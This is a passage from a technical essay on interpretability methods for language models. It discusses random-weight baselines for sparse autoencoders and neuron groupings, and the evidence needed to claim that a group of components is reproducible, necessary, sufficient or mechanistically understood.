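Some structure comes from the architecture and the text, without any training of the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on versions of Pythia with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders reconstructed the activity about as well as autoencoders for trained models did. Their features also scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability.

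A likely reason is that a feature of a random model can respond to one particular word, which makes the feature easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

Repeating Yu and colleagues' naming procedure on a copy of Qwen2.5 with random weights would provide the same comparison for groups of neurons. If the copy's modules also got names such as "Writing" and "Algorithmic Programming", the names might reflect only the different words in each kind of text.

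A model with random weights is less useful as a baseline for ablation, because it can't do the tasks that ablation might disrupt. It also differs from the trained model in almost every respect, so finding clearer groups in the trained model shows that training affects the grouping, but not that the groups have functions. To test whether they do, researchers need to compare groups within the trained model.

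### What each claim needs

The weakest useful claim is that a grouping is reproducible. To test this, researchers should rebuild the correlation network from different texts, rerun the grouping algorithm with different random seeds, and vary the threshold and resolution. The groups should stay similar by a measure such as the adjusted Rand index, and scrambled data should not give equally clear groups. If the claim is about a type of model rather than a single copy, researchers should also test copies trained from different seeds.

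Showing that groups match known functions requires labels from independent experiments and baselines for anything else that could predict those labels, such as layer position or prompt wording. A poor match doesn't rule out the stronger claims, because a group can be important to how the model works without matching any existing label.

To show that a group of neurons or attention heads is necessary for a behaviour, researchers have to remove the group and test the model on new text. Removing it should harm the behaviour more than removing other groups matched for size, layer and typical activity. The harm should persist when researchers replace the group's activations with average or resampled values instead of zeros. If the claim is that the group specifically serves one behaviour, removing it should harm other behaviours less. If removal does little harm, researchers should check whether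 other components are compensating before calling the group unnecessary.

Sufficiency requires the reverse test, in which researchers keep the group and remove the other components or hold them fixed. The claim extends only to the components they removed or held fixed. A group that is sufficient in the intact model may still be an incomplete account of the behaviour. When Gong and colleagues added the missing heads they had recovered to an indirect-object circuit, its incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

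The strongest claim researchers can make about a group is that they understand its mechanism. To support it, they should be able to say what input each member uses, what it computes and how later components use the result. Evidence that the group is necessary and sufficient for a behavior isn't enough to show this. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of their groups may carry out successive steps, while others may only push the prediction in the same direction at several layers.

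An explanation is convincing if it predicts the results of new interventions. Feucht and colleagues' account of the odd-or-even neurons in Llama's addition circuit does this. Ahmad and colleagues tried to predict the size of their slopes from the weights alone, and within each model the rank correlation between predicted and measured sizes was between 0.55 and 0.82. But the weights predicted a component's ordinary effect in the intact model about as well, so they don't yet explain why some components compensate for damage and others don't.
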